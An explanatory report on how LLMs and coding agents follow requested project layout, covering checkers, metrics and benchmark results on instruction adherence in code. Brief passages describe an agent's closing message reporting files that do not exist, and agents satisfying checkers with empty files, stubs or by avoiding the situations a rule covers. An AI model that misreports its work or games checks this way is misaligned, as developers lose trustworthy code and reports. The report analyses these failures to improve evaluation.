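# Instruction adherence in LLM code generation: why generated projects omit requested structure, and whether feedback loops enforce it

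## What does it mean for generated code to follow the requested structure?

Developers who ask a large language model to write a whole program describe in ordinary English what the program should do. Many also describe how its code should be organised: which directories and files must exist, what belongs in each, and which parts may depend on which. These requests about organisation are structural requirements, and structural compliance is the degree to which the delivered files meet them. It is separate from functional correctness, which is whether the program does its job. Developers mostly check functional correctness by running tests.

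### From a prompt to files on disk

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the book's example, the model is given the text "So long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. If it adds "all", the model then assigns "the" a probability of 0.77. The software generates a thousand-line program by repeating this step many thousands of times.

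A prompt is the text that a user gives a language model. Developers train these models further on hundreds of thousands of questions, answers and other instructions, so that a fitting response becomes a likely continuation of the prompt. Including the path `src/repositories` in a prompt makes a file at that path more likely to appear in the output but does not guarantee it, whereas a setting in an ordinary program either takes effect or raises an error.

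A model outputs only text. By itself, it cannot edit files, run tests or remember an earlier session (*Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering*, 2026). In a plain chat, a request for a project produces one long reply containing blocks of code, perhaps each under a file name, and the user has to create the files. If the user pastes a block into the wrong directory, the project ends up with the wrong structure through no fault of the model.

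A coding agent takes over that work. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) cites Willison's definition of an agent as a model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", and reserves the term coding agent for one whose tools let it read and write files and execute programs. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a tool call, a request in a fixed format for an action such as listing a directory. If it returns a tool call, the software carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message. An agent can make hundreds of calls before that point, and its main product is often the code on the user's disk rather than the message.

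In this basic form, the loop stops when the model produces a certain kind of output, without first checking the files on disk against the request. Unless another step does that check, an agent's closing message can report a file that does not exist.

The software around the model is called a harness, scaffold or agent framework. It supplies the tools, the standing instructions and the stopping rule, and it selects the text that the model receives at each step. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) says that updating this layer can fundamentally alter an agent's behaviour even when the model stays the same. Frameworks vary widely in size. *Constraint decay* (Dente, Satriani and Papotti, 2026), a study of agents that build web back ends, used Mini-SWE-Agent, which is about 100 lines of Python and gives the model only a command line, and OpenHands, which has dedicated tools for editing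 files, searching code and tracking tasks. A test of whether an agent follows a requested structure therefore always tests the model and framework together.

### A book-lending service as an example

Suppose a developer wants a web service, written in Python, through which a library lends books. The prompt describes the behaviour (members borrow and return copies, and nobody can borrow a copy that is already out) and then lists ten paths that the project must contain:

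```
src/routes
src/services
src/repositories
src/models
tests/unit
tests/integration
docs
migrations
README.md
pyproject.toml
```

The developer adds one rule: routes may call services, services may call repositories, and never the reverse.

The four directories under `src` hold the program itself. Code in `routes` receives web requests and sends back responses, and code in `services` applies the lending rules. Code in `repositories` reads and writes the database, and `models` defines what a book, a member or a loan is. Tests of single parts go in `tests/unit`, and tests of several parts working together go in `tests/integration`. The scripts in `migrations` alter the database's tables when the program changes. `README.md` introduces the project, and `pyproject.toml` is a central configuration file. Real Python's *project layout* lists its contents as the project's metadata, dependencies,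 build information and tool settings.

Routes, services and repositories are layers here, meaning sections of an application ordered so that code in a higher layer can use code in a lower one but not the reverse. Layer Linter's *Core concepts* explains that a layer in Python can be a single file or a package of several files. One file uses code from another by importing it, with a line such as `from services.loans import lend_book`. A file in `routes` may contain that line, but a file in `services` may not import anything from `routes`, even indirectly through a third file.

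The word "repository" has two senses in this field, and Dente and colleagues use both. Usually it means the store that holds a project's files and their change history. In layered designs it also means the code that handles data access, which is what `src/repositories` contains.

### Working code and compliant code

Whether generated code follows the requested structure is separate from whether it works. A model could answer the lending request with a single file, `main.py`, that handles every loan and return correctly. That project would pass any test that sends web requests and inspects the responses, but it would contain none of the ten paths. Another project could have all ten paths and every import in the permitted direction, yet still lend the same copy to two people at once.

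Dente and colleagues tested behaviour and structure separately. They ran the same 291 assertions about web responses against every program, however the agent had organised its code, and used separate scripts to check the source for the layers, database and database library that the prompt required. A run succeeded only if it passed both. Among 194 failed runs by the model Qwen3-Coder-Next in Mini-SWE-Agent, about 71% had a running server with the correct routes but behaved incorrectly.

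Their use of "structural" covers more than layout, though. It includes the choice of database, which has little to do with where files go, so a drop in their scores does not by itself show that agents put files in the wrong place.

A single specification can also mix structural and behavioural requirements. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) gave six models the design of a task-management service with six hard rules. One structural rule confines the handling of web requests to a single component. Another rule governs behaviour by letting a task move only forward, from "todo" to "in-progress" to "done", and inspecting directories or imports would not reveal a breach of it.

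### Five kinds of structural requirement

Structural requirements differ in what somebody would have to look at to tell whether the project meets them.

| Kind | What the developer requires | A breach in the lending service |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | A path exists | The project has no `migrations` directory |
| Placement | Code sits in the right path | A database query sits in `src/routes` |
| Naming | Files and directories carry the agreed names | The data-access directory is `src/repository`, in the singular |
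| Dependency direction | Layers import only from layers they may use | A file in `src/services` imports from `src/routes` |
| Exclusion | The project contains nothing unrequested | The project includes a second web framework |

Canedo's specification contains all five kinds of requirement. It lists a file tree with paths such as `src/router.ts` and `src/event-bus.ts` (presence). It keeps web handling in the router and puts each service in its own file (placement), and one version refers to service files by the pattern `*-service.ts` (naming). Services may not import one another (dependency direction), and the project may not use packages from npm, the public library of JavaScript code (exclusion).

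Presence is the easiest kind to satisfy, since an empty `docs` directory will do, but it overlaps with the other kinds. A model that writes good data-access code into `src/repository` has broken a naming rule and, on a literal reading, also left out a required path. A model that follows common Python practice can also miss required paths. The example tree in the Python Packaging User Guide's *src layout vs flat layout* puts the modules in a single package directory inside `src`. Following that layout, a model might produce `src/book_lending/routes` and its three siblings. Four of the ten required paths would then be missing, although most Python programmers would find the result sensible.

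The dependency rule also leaves unclear whether a route may skip the services and call a repository directly. It may not if the developer's sentence lists every permitted call, but it may if the sentence only bans upward calls. Import Linter's *Layers*, the documentation of a tool that tests such rules, uses the looser sense, in which higher layers may depend on lower ones in general. Dente and colleagues' prompt removes the ambiguity by stating that only the services layer may access data storage code.

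Developers tend not to say which files a project should leave out. The lending prompt lists the files that must exist but doesn't rule out others, so a `Dockerfile` at the top of the project breaks no written rule. A developer who lists ten paths may still not want any extra files.

### Why developers specify structure

Structure matters largely because it makes code easier to maintain. If all database code is in `src/repositories`, a programmer who has to change the database knows which files to open. If the routes also contain queries, the programmer has to search for them and will probably miss some. Software engineers call a program's gradual drift from its intended design "architectural erosion". Canedo's specification gives reasons alongside its rules. Services communicate through a shared event channel so that they stay independent, and each service owns its data to prevent bugs caused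 by two parts of a program changing the same data.

A misnamed file causes more trouble for many tools than for programmers, because the tools look for files under fixed names. By default, the Python test runner pytest collects tests from files named `test_*.py` or `*_test.py`, according to its *Good Integration Practices*. In a default run, pytest would skip a file called `loan_checks.py` in `tests/unit`, even if it contained excellent tests.

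Putting code under `src` also has a technical purpose. Python searches the current working directory first when it resolves an import, so it uses a package it finds there even if another copy is installed. According to the Python Packaging User Guide, this can lead to subtle packaging mistakes in which files are left out of the released version. Keeping importable code in a separate directory helps prevent these mistakes, but it adds an installation step before the program will run.

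Missing files can also stop a program from working at all, so the two measures are not fully independent. In the tests by Dente and colleagues, the evaluation machine installs the Python packages named in `requirements.txt` and starts the server by running `run.sh`. An agent that wrote a flawless server but omitted `run.sh` would score close to zero on behaviour.

Other requirements are team conventions. Whether tests live beside the code or in their own directory is partly a matter of taste, but a project is easier to review when everyone does the same thing. Such conventions often exist only in the code. Dente and colleagues also gave agents 20 tasks in existing projects from which they had removed a feature. The prompt contained the specification of the web interface and one sentence of instruction, and the agent had to work out the layering from the remaining files.

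### Where a developer can write the request

The obvious place to request a structure is the prompt, where the request applies to the task at hand, but it may be a small part of a long text. In the fullest prompts used by Dente and colleagues, about 500 lines of interface specification come before a few lines of rules about layers, directories and mandatory files. In a long session, tool results also accumulate after the prompt, and a model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context window. When the window fills, a framework may replace the conversation with a summary, and *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, warns that detailed instructions from early on may be lost.

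Anthropic advises putting lasting rules in an instruction file, a text file kept with the project that the agent reads at the start of each session. Claude Code reads one called CLAUDE.md. Many other agents read AGENTS.md, an open format that more than 60,000 open-source projects use, according to the format's own site. The file is ordinary Markdown with no required fields. Developers fill it with build commands, testing instructions and code conventions, and they can also list where relevant code is and which files need special handling, as Kearns (2026) notes in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*. If a large project has several such files, the one nearest to the edited code takes precedence, but an explicit instruction from the user in the chat overrides them all. The model receives an instruction file as more text in its input. Bolin describes how Codex gathers standing user instructions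 from several sources and places them ahead of the user's own message.

An output schema, by contrast, is a formal description of the shape a reply must have, such as a JSON object (a common text format for structured data) with one mandatory field for each of the ten paths in the lending service. A developer can enforce the schema with constrained decoding, which restricts the tokens the model can choose. As *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes it, a separate component checks each candidate token against the constraints at every step and sets the probability of any that would violate them to zero.

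## How is compliance with a requested structure checked?

A checker is a program or a second model that determines whether delivered code meets a requirement. A program can compare file paths, parse source code or run tests, while a model can read the project and assess whether it complies. The table shows which of the five kinds of structural requirement each can check.

| Checker | Presence | Placement | Naming | Dependency direction | Exclusion |
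|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path comparison | Yes | No | Files and directories | No | Files and directories |
| Source parser | No | Partly | Functions and classes | Yes | Imported packages |
| Tests | Only paths the program needs | No | Only names the program needs | No | No |
| Model judge | Yes, with errors | Yes, with errors | Yes, with errors | Yes, with errors | Yes, with errors |

### Comparing paths with a manifest

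The simplest checker compares the paths on disk with a manifest, a machine-readable list of the paths a project must contain. The ten lines in the lending prompt could serve as the manifest. A short script can make the comparison without opening any of the files.

Suppose an agent delivers eight of the ten requested paths, leaving out `migrations` and `tests/integration`, and adds `Dockerfile`, `scripts` and `src/utils`. Recall is the share of requested paths that the agent delivered. Precision is the share of delivered paths that the developer requested.

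```
recall    = requested paths delivered / all requested paths = 8/10 = 0.80
precision = requested paths delivered / all delivered paths = 8/11 = 0.73
```

*Contract-Coding* (2026), which proposes a method for generating whole repositories, combines the two in an F1 score. The score is twice the number of matching paths divided by the combined size of the two lists, here 16/21, or 0.76. Missing and redundant files both lower the score.

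Precision depends on what the script counts as a path. A file inside `src/routes` should count as part of that directory, because otherwise every useful file the agent writes there would lower the score. Low precision is not necessarily a breach, since the lending prompt doesn't rule out extra files. The script can only report the three extra paths, and the developer has to decide whether they matter.

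### Parsing the source code

A checker has to read the code to find out whether a service imports from a route. A parser turns source code into a syntax tree, in which every import, function and class is a node. For the lending service, the checker would collect the imports, find the file each one points to, look up the layers of both files and report any pair that the developer's rule forbids. It can also follow chains of imports to catch indirect breaches. Unlike a plain text search, it won't flag a comment that mentions `routes`.

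A parser-based check shows only what it was programmed to test. *Contract-Coding* extracts the internal imports from every Python file and counts one as valid if the target file exists and defines the imported name. This catches references to missing modules, but it would also accept an import from `services` up to `routes`. Dente and colleagues' scripts instead check for the required layers.

In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built checkers for 30 coding instructions. They started from the more than 800 rules in Ruff, a Python linter (a tool that scans code for rule violations). Where no rule fitted, they analysed the syntax tree or matched text patterns. Every checker returns pass or fail, always with the same result for the same code. The instructions cover style, logic, documentation, error handling and libraries, so they are closer to naming and exclusion rules than to directory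 layout.

Parsing code for import statements will miss a module that a Python program loads at runtime, using a name it assembles as a string. Checking whether code is in the right place is even harder. An import of a database library in `src/routes` suggests a misplaced query, but a route can also run a query without that import, through a connection that other code passes to it. The check can also flag a query that doesn't exist, if a route imports the library only to recognise its error messages.

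### Running the program

Tests check whether a program behaves correctly but reveal little about its structure. *RepoGenesis* (2026) deploys each generated web service and measures whether it starts, how much of the interface it covers and whether it passes the test cases. *RepoMod-Bench* (2026) tests only a program's public interface (its command line or web address), so the same tests can grade any implementation. This design is right for comparing behaviour, but a lending service written in a single `main.py` could pass even if the user requested a different structure.

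A test detects a missing path only if the program needs it. *Contract-Coding* installs each project's dependencies and requires the program to run for 60 seconds without crashing. If `src/models` were missing from the lending service, imports from it would probably crash the program at launch, but the program would still run without `docs`.

### Asking a second model

Some placement requirements depend on what the code means. For example, if the lending rules belong in `src/services`, a route that refuses a loan because the copy is already out violates that requirement, even if all its imports are allowed. A model judge can catch this by reading the requirement and the code and returning a verdict.

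*RealBench* (2026) uses DeepWiki, a coding agent that analyses repositories, to describe what each generated project does and draw a diagram of its classes. A participant with three years of programming experience corrects this output, and the benchmark uses the corrected version to score how well the project matches the requested design. This method can assess an architecture that no import rule captures, but the manual correction makes it laborious to repeat after every change.

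Two benchmarks of code constraints report how closely model judges agree with people. In *CodeIF* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025), three experts annotated 150 instances, and GPT-4's verdicts correlated with theirs at 0.87, compared with 0.85 among the experts themselves. *CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025) uses Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, and reports 0.83 between GPT-4o-mini and people and 0.84 between people. On these samples, the judges agreed with people about as closely as people agreed with each other. However, both figures pool many kinds of constraint, so they do not establish how well a model judges layout.

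Model judges can also be too lenient. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) checked responses to the same kind of text-writing task with both programs and GPT-4o. When prompts contained five instructions, 57.4% of responses met all five according to the programs, compared with 81.5% according to GPT-4o. The gap widened as the number of instructions grew. Many of these instructions concerned length, letter case or punctuation, which a program can check exactly. A program can also check exactly whether a path such as `src/services` exists, so there is little reason to use a model for that.

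A yes-or-no verdict can hide partial compliance, such as a project with nine database queries in `src/repositories` and one in a route. *MCJudgeBench* (2026) compares judges' verdicts on each constraint with a label of "yes", "partial" or "no", but its tasks are general text rather than code.

### From text instructions to code

These methods grew out of work on ordinary text. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu et al., 2023) introduced the IFEval benchmark to avoid the cost of human graders and the errors of model judges. IFEval uses only "verifiable instructions", such as a minimum word count, that a simple program can check. It has 541 prompts covering 25 types of instruction.

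Even these simple checks produced false failures. If a prompt asks for an email ending in "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, an exact comparison fails because of the formatting marks. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a loose score. Their program tries every combination of removing the formatting marks, the first line and the last line, and passes the response if any version complies. This raised the share of prompts on which GPT-4 followed every instruction from 76.9% to 79.3%. It also created a risk of false passes, because deleting the first line can bring an overlong answer under its word limit.

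*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) added constraints to a prompt one at a time, up to five. Nearly half of its instructions were open-ended, so it used GPT-4 to judge the responses to those. On a sample of 100 cases, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three experts 88% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 85% of the time. Agreement depended heavily on the judge's prompt. It fell to 79% when the prompt no longer showed how the constraints had accumulated, and to 67% when the judge gave a single quality score instead.

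By 2025, many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only two billion parameters. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) wrote 58 new types of constraint, on which leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. They concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types. They also used checkers to provide rewards in training, which raised one model's IFEval score from 82.4 to 92.2. Models trained this way tended to prioritize the constraint over the task. A model rewarded only for the presence of files could plausibly learn to create files with nothing useful in them.

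In 2025, benchmarks for code adopted both program checks and model judges. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) used the two scoring formulas from *FollowBench*. In 2026, *Contract-Coding* and *RealBench* applied structural checks to whole repositories.

### Soft and hard satisfaction

Jiang and colleagues consider *m* tasks with *n* constraints each. They set *s*ᵢⱼ to 1 if the response to task *i* meets constraint *j*, and 0 otherwise.

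```
soft satisfaction rate = (1/mn) × Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ
hard satisfaction rate = (1/m)  × Σᵢ Πⱼ sᵢⱼ
```

The soft rate is the share of individual constraints that the responses meet. The hard rate is the share of tasks in which the response meets every constraint. It multiplies the constraint scores within each task, so a single zero makes the task's score zero. If each of the ten required paths is one constraint, the lending project with eight of them has a soft score of 0.80 and a hard score of 0. With nine, the soft score would rise to 0.90 and the hard score would still be 0.

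When tasks have different numbers of constraints, there are two ways to compute a soft rate. Suppose one response meets both of its two constraints and another meets five of ten. *CodeIF* would average the two shares to get 0.75, while IFEval would pool all twelve constraints to get 0.58. The abbreviation "CSR" is also used inconsistently. It means the hard rate in *CodeIF* and *CIFE*, but the soft rate in *OctoBench* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether coding agents follow instructions from several sources at once.

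The hard rate falls quickly as constraints accumulate. If a model meets each constraint independently with probability *p*, it meets all *n* with probability *p*ⁿ. For example, a model that gets each path right 95% of the time would deliver a complete five-path project 77% of the time, a ten-path project 60% of the time and a twenty-path project 36% of the time.

This figure changes if failures are correlated. An agent that omits `tests/unit` may well omit `tests/integration` too, and when failures cluster in the same projects, more of the other projects meet every constraint. A soft rate of 0.95 over ten constraints is compatible with any hard rate from 0.50 to 0.95. The hard rate is 0.95 if every project meets either all ten constraints or none. It is 0.50 if failures never coincide, because each flawed project then lacks exactly one path and half of all projects are flawed.

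Measured hard rates can be far higher than they would be if checks passed or failed independently. In *FollowBench*, GPT-4 had a soft rate of 72.3% with five constraints. Independence would give a hard rate of about 20%, but the measured rate was 61.9%. In *OctoBench*, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 85.6% of checks, with about 33 checks per task. Independence would give a hard rate below 1%, but Ding and colleagues measured 28.1%. Differences in task difficulty probably explain part of the gap, since a model can pass every check on an easy task and fail several on a hard one.

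The calculation can also be too optimistic, because adding constraints may lower *p* itself. Harada and colleagues multiplied the success rates of individual instructions to predict the hard rate, for text with ten instructions and code with six. The predictions were off by 0.34 for text and 0.31 for code when each instruction's rate was measured alone, but by only 0.02 and 0.01 when the rates were measured with all the instructions present. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, kept to a maximum line length 99% of the time when that was the only instruction, but 20% of the time alongside five others. Zhong and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Claude 4 Opus followed a single added instruction in 88.8% of tasks, which would predict 55% for five instructions if they were independent, but it followed all five in only 46.8%.

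Hard rates also magnify disagreements between judges. In *OctoBench*, the three judges' soft rates for Claude Opus 4.5 ranged from 85.0% to 86.9%, while their hard rates ranged from 25.9% to 31.3%. A small difference between two models' hard rates may therefore reflect the judge more than the models.

### How a check can mislead

An agent could satisfy the lending manifest by creating eight empty directories and two empty files. Recall, precision and the hard score would all be 1.00. The F1 formula in *Contract-Coding* compares only paths, so an empty file under the right name counts as a match, even though the paper says the score penalises "Hollow Skeleton" projects. A stricter checker could require each source directory to contain code that defines something. *RealBench* takes a similar approach, measuring the share of the designed classes, functions and methods that the model produced.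 A stub, a function that has a name but does no work, can still pass this check unless a test calls it.

Some checks pass because the code contains nothing for them to test. A lending service in a single `main.py` has no import from `services` to `routes`, so it obeys the dependency rule. Ding and colleagues exclude a conditional check from the score if the agent never triggered its condition. The agent then gets no credit for that check, but they acknowledge that it could still escape a rule by avoiding the situation where the rule applies. The rigorous satisfaction rate in *CodeIF* suits this problem better because it counts a constraint only if the response also meets the constraints it depends on. If the import rule depended on `src/routes` and `src/services` existing, the single-file project would get no credit for its imports.

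A checker can also reject a layout that would work just as well for the developer. If the agent puts the four layers under `src/book_lending` and delivers the other six paths as requested, recall and precision both fall to 0.60. The developer could adapt the idea of IFEval's loose score by ignoring the package directory when comparing paths. But if a deployment script expects `src/routes` at that exact path, the looser check would pass a project that breaks the script. Comparison with a reference repository can likewise penalize a sensible alternative where the prompt left the layout open.

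Git, the version control system that most software projects use, causes a less obvious false failure. It records directories only as part of file paths, so it does not store empty ones. Suppose the agent creates an empty `migrations` directory. The directory appears in a listing on the agent's machine, but after the agent commits the project, it is missing from the fresh copy that the grader downloads, and the checker reports an omission that the agent did not make. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) scores a replay of the generated repository in a fresh container (an isolated environment), so the agent's intermediate work counts only if the delivered files reflect it. That rule is sound, but a grader that followed it and transferred the project through Git would lose the empty directory.

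Git does not track empty directories, and in a new lending service the paths most at risk of being lost this way are `docs`, `migrations` and `tests/integration`. Developers usually keep an empty directory by putting a placeholder file in it, often called `.gitkeep`. An agent that checks its own work should do so on a fresh Git clone, since its working directory will still contain the empty folders that the developer never receives.

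## How many listed requirements does a short program satisfy?

Many tests of instruction following use programs short enough for a model to write in one reply. Researchers add a list of constraints to an existing programming exercise and check whether the model's program meets each one. The strongest models in these tests meet most of the constraints, but many of their programs miss at least one.

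### Seven constraints per program

*CIFE*, published in December 2025, contains 1,000 Python tasks with about seven constraints each. The tasks come from four existing collections, which include data-science exercises and questions people had asked chatbots. The constraints fall into 13 categories, such as error handling, security, and code structure and modularity.

Gunnu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to write the constraints in four steps. It selected categories that suited the task, extracted the requirements already in the text, proposed new ones, and removed any that were vague, redundant or irrelevant. For example, the constraints added to a task to write an inventory management web service include returning every response as JSON and using appropriate status codes. The researchers then worked the remaining constraints into the task description, so the tested models received continuous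 text rather than a checklist. Human experts rated a sample of the constraints above 4.8 out of 5 for relevance, for objectivity and for expressing only one requirement.

GPT-4o-mini also graded the programs, marking whether each one met each constraint and labelling it completely correct, partially correct or wrong. The C2A score (code correctness and constraint adherence) combines these grades. Suppose there are *N* tasks, task *i* has *k*ᵢ constraints, and *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the program for task *i* meets constraint *j* and 0 otherwise.

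```
C2A = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[program i is completely correct and Σⱼ aᵢⱼ = kᵢ]
```

The bracketed term equals 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. C2A is therefore the share of programs that are completely correct and meet every constraint, so it cannot exceed the hard satisfaction rate.

The table gives results for seven of the 14 models. The last column shows what the hard rate would be if every task had seven constraints and the model met each one independently.

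| Model | Soft rate | Hard rate | C2A | Hard rate if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 96.7% | 84.0% | 72.0% | 79% |
| GPT-4o | 92.4% | 65.6% | 47.9% | 58% |
| Phi-4 | 91.5% | 63.7% | 38.2% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 63.8% | 31.0% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.4% | 58.6% | 30.5% | 49% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 82.4% | 39.3% | 15.2% | 26% |
| Granite 3.1 2B | 69.1% | 17.7% | 5.5% | 8% |

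According to the paper's abstract, strong models exceed 90% partial adherence, but their strict adherence is only between 39% and 66%. The detailed results are somewhat better, with six models above 90% partial adherence and their strict adherence ranging from 58.6% to 84.0%. The 39% figure matches Granite 3.3 8B, whose partial adherence is well below 90%. A version of that model that reasons before answering reached 44.9% strict adherence.

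Models that meet the constraints equally often can still differ in C2A, the share of compliant programs that are also completely correct. GPT-4o and Qwen3-8B met the whole list about equally often, but 73% of GPT-4o's compliant programs were completely correct, compared with 49% of Qwen3-8B's. These correctness verdicts are weaker evidence than the constraint verdicts because GPT-4o-mini read the programs without running them, and the comparison with human annotators did not cover correctness.

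### Why the hard rate is so much lower

If a model meets each constraint 90% of the time and failures are independent, it will meet all seven constraints on a list only 48% of the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). A hard rate (the share of lists met in full) of about one half therefore doesn't suggest that a model handles lists especially badly.

As in *FollowBench* and *OctoBench*, the measured hard rates are higher than they would be if constraints failed independently, here by eight points for GPT-4o and ten for Granite 3.1 2B. The gap arises because failures cluster and, to a small extent, because the lists vary in length. If each constraint is met 90% of the time, an even mix of tasks with four and ten constraints has a predicted hard rate of 50%, compared with 48% if every task had seven.

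The comparison can't show whether a longer list makes each constraint harder to meet. Hard rates in *CIFE* fall as the number of constraints grows, but they would fall even if each constraint stayed equally easy. Judging errors also accumulate as constraints are added. If the judge wrongly failed 2% of the constraints that programs met, about 13% of perfect programs with seven constraints would receive at least one false failure.

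Most of the stronger models' failing programs broke only a small share of their constraints. GPT-4o programs that broke at least one constraint broke 22% of their list on average, or about one and a half constraints out of seven.

### The same model with a different list

*CodeIF* (Yan et al.) tested 35 models on 1,200 tasks in Java, Python, Go and C++, with about 13 constraints each. DeepSeek-V3 met the most constraints, averaging 82.1% per task (the soft rate), and met every constraint in 41.4% of tasks (the hard rate). Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a lower soft rate (72.7%) but a higher hard rate (44.4%), because the programs in which it missed any constraint missed about half of them on average, compared with 31% for DeepSeek-V3.

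Phi-4's soft rate was 91.5% in *CIFE* and 69.8% in *CodeIF*, and its hard rates were 63.7% and 31.2%. Longer lists of constraints would by themselves lower the hard rate, but they don't directly explain the lower soft rate. The choice of constraints probably matters more, although the two benchmarks also used different judges. In *CIFE*, GPT-4o-mini wrote constraints to suit each task, and a competent programmer would meet many of them without being told. *CodeIF* adapted 50 templates, some of which go against common habits, such as requiring global variables or forbidding `if` statements. It found that models often used `if` even when explicitly told not to.

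Zhong and colleagues deliberately made their list difficult by dropping any candidate instruction that Gemini 2.5 Flash followed more than 90% of the time with no loss of correctness. A compliance rate therefore depends as much on the list as on the model, and a developer whose requirements match common practice can expect better results than one whose requirements are unusual.

### Instructions at the start or afterwards

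Constraints written by a model may not be the ones developers care about. *CODEALIGNBENCH* (Mehralian, Shar and colleagues, 2025) takes its constraints from 30 software developers, ten each for Python, Java and JavaScript. The developers compared pairs of correct solutions to the same problem, chose the one they preferred and wrote instructions that would improve the other. The final catalogue has 228 instructions, such as "Use list comprehensions" and "Add comments to complex main logic of the code".

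The researchers then tested ten models in two settings. In one, the model received the problem and an instruction together. In the other, it received the instruction as a follow-up, along with an existing solution to revise. All ten models did better with follow-ups in all three languages. In Python, GPT-5 followed 74% of instructions that came with the problem and 90% of follow-ups. For GPT-4o, the figures were 51% and 83%.

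Mehralian and colleagues suggest that the existing code provides useful context, or that revising a solution is simpler than solving a problem and following an instruction at once. The checking method may also have helped, because the checker could compare new code with old for follow-ups but had only the finished program in the other setting. Compliance with an instruction such as "Remove unnecessary comments from the code" is easier to recognise when there is an earlier version to compare. The size of the gain also depended on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4's advantage on Java follow-ups was 23 points when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge and 14 points when GPT-5 was.

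*CodeIF-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found no consistent advantage to giving an instruction in a follow-up. It gave models the same instructions, based on real code-review comments, in either the first or the second round of a conversation. On self-contained tasks, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 47.3% to 50.1% when the instruction came second, but GPT-4-Turbo's fell from 51.4% to 46.2%.

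*CodeIF-Bench* (Wang et al.) required the program to pass the tests for both the instruction and the original task, whereas *CODEALIGNBENCH* (Mehralian et al.) scored only the instruction. A revision that follows the instruction but breaks the program would therefore succeed only in *CODEALIGNBENCH*.

Zhong and colleagues added five instructions to everyday programming tasks, either all in one prompt or one per turn. Adding them one per turn raised the average hard rate by 3 to 4.5 points, but the models' success on the original tests fell by 9.3% relative to the unmodified task, compared with 5.8% when all the instructions came in one prompt. A developer who adds requirements one by one may get better compliance, but should rerun the tests after each change.

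The advantage of follow-ups may also not last through a long conversation. In *CodeIF-Bench*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 50.9% of self-contained tasks with one instruction but only 26.4% in conversations of several rounds. Each round added an instruction while the earlier tests still applied, so some of this decline again comes from the growing list of instructions. Unlike the benchmark MultiCodeIF, none of these studies reported failed checks back to the model.

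Surrounding code made even a single instruction harder to satisfy. Adding one instruction lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate from 60.0% to 50.9% on self-contained tasks, and from 56.6% to 26.3% on tasks that depended on other code in the same file.

### Models tested in late 2026

All the models discussed so far date from 2025 or earlier. In *CIFE*, the gap between the soft and hard rates was smaller for the best model, o3-mini (13 points), than for GPT-4o (27 points). Tests from the second half of 2026 still show a wide gap, but they involve coding agents working on larger projects.

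*MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents about 13 constraints in each turn of a growing project. The best model, GLM-5.2, met 80.4% of the constraints but met all of them in only 12.7% of turns. In the first two turns, when the project was smallest, it met 85.8% of constraints and the full list 27.6% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 met a slightly smaller share of constraints on the similarly long lists in *CodeIF* but completed 41.4% of the lists. In *ANCHOR* (2026), which tests agents on changes to existing projects, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 70.1% on one measure of compliance and passed the whole checklist in 19.0% of tasks.

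Many of these constraints concern how the agent works, such as which tools it uses and what it records in a log, and have no equivalent in a short program. The results therefore don't show that newer models follow instructions less well. They also give no sign that the gap has narrowed, but they can't settle the question for short programs. Testing the newest models on *CIFE* or *CodeIF* would give a fair comparison.

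The gap between the soft and hard rates can also change for reasons unrelated to compliance. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested models on combinations of constraints and found that Gemini Pro used the required answer tags only 46.9% of the time. When the tags were missing, the checker often scored the model's reasoning text instead of its answer, which lowered the soft rate. When the model produced a clean answer, it tended to pass every constraint, so its hard rate stayed relatively high.

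### How much of this concerns structure?

Benchmark results differ on whether structure is harder than other requirements, largely because "structure" means different things in them. The sample constraint for "code structure and modularity" in *CIFE* forbids built-in sorting functions, which is unrelated to where code goes. Gunnu and colleagues name security, privacy and optimisation as the hardest areas, and input and output handling and error handling as easier ones, but place code structure in neither group. Their filter also removed some constraints closer to layout. In the inventory task, it dropped a request to organise the code into a function for each endpoint (an address at which the service accepts requests) because a judge could not verify this directly in some solutions.

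The "file" category in *CodeIF* is more relevant. It covers the code's package name and the libraries the code must use or avoid. DeepSeek-V3 met 76.2% of these constraints, compared with 87.3% of class constraints and 86.6% of function constraints. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored lower on file constraints than on any of the other seven categories.

In *CODEALIGNBENCH*, structural instructions were generally the easiest to follow. When the instructions were given together with a Python problem, GPT-5 followed 90% of structural instructions, 77% of semantic ones (about algorithms, performance and correctness) and 55% of cosmetic ones. But "structural" there refers to the form of the code, such as using a dictionary or avoiding nested functions, and a model can often comply by changing a few lines.

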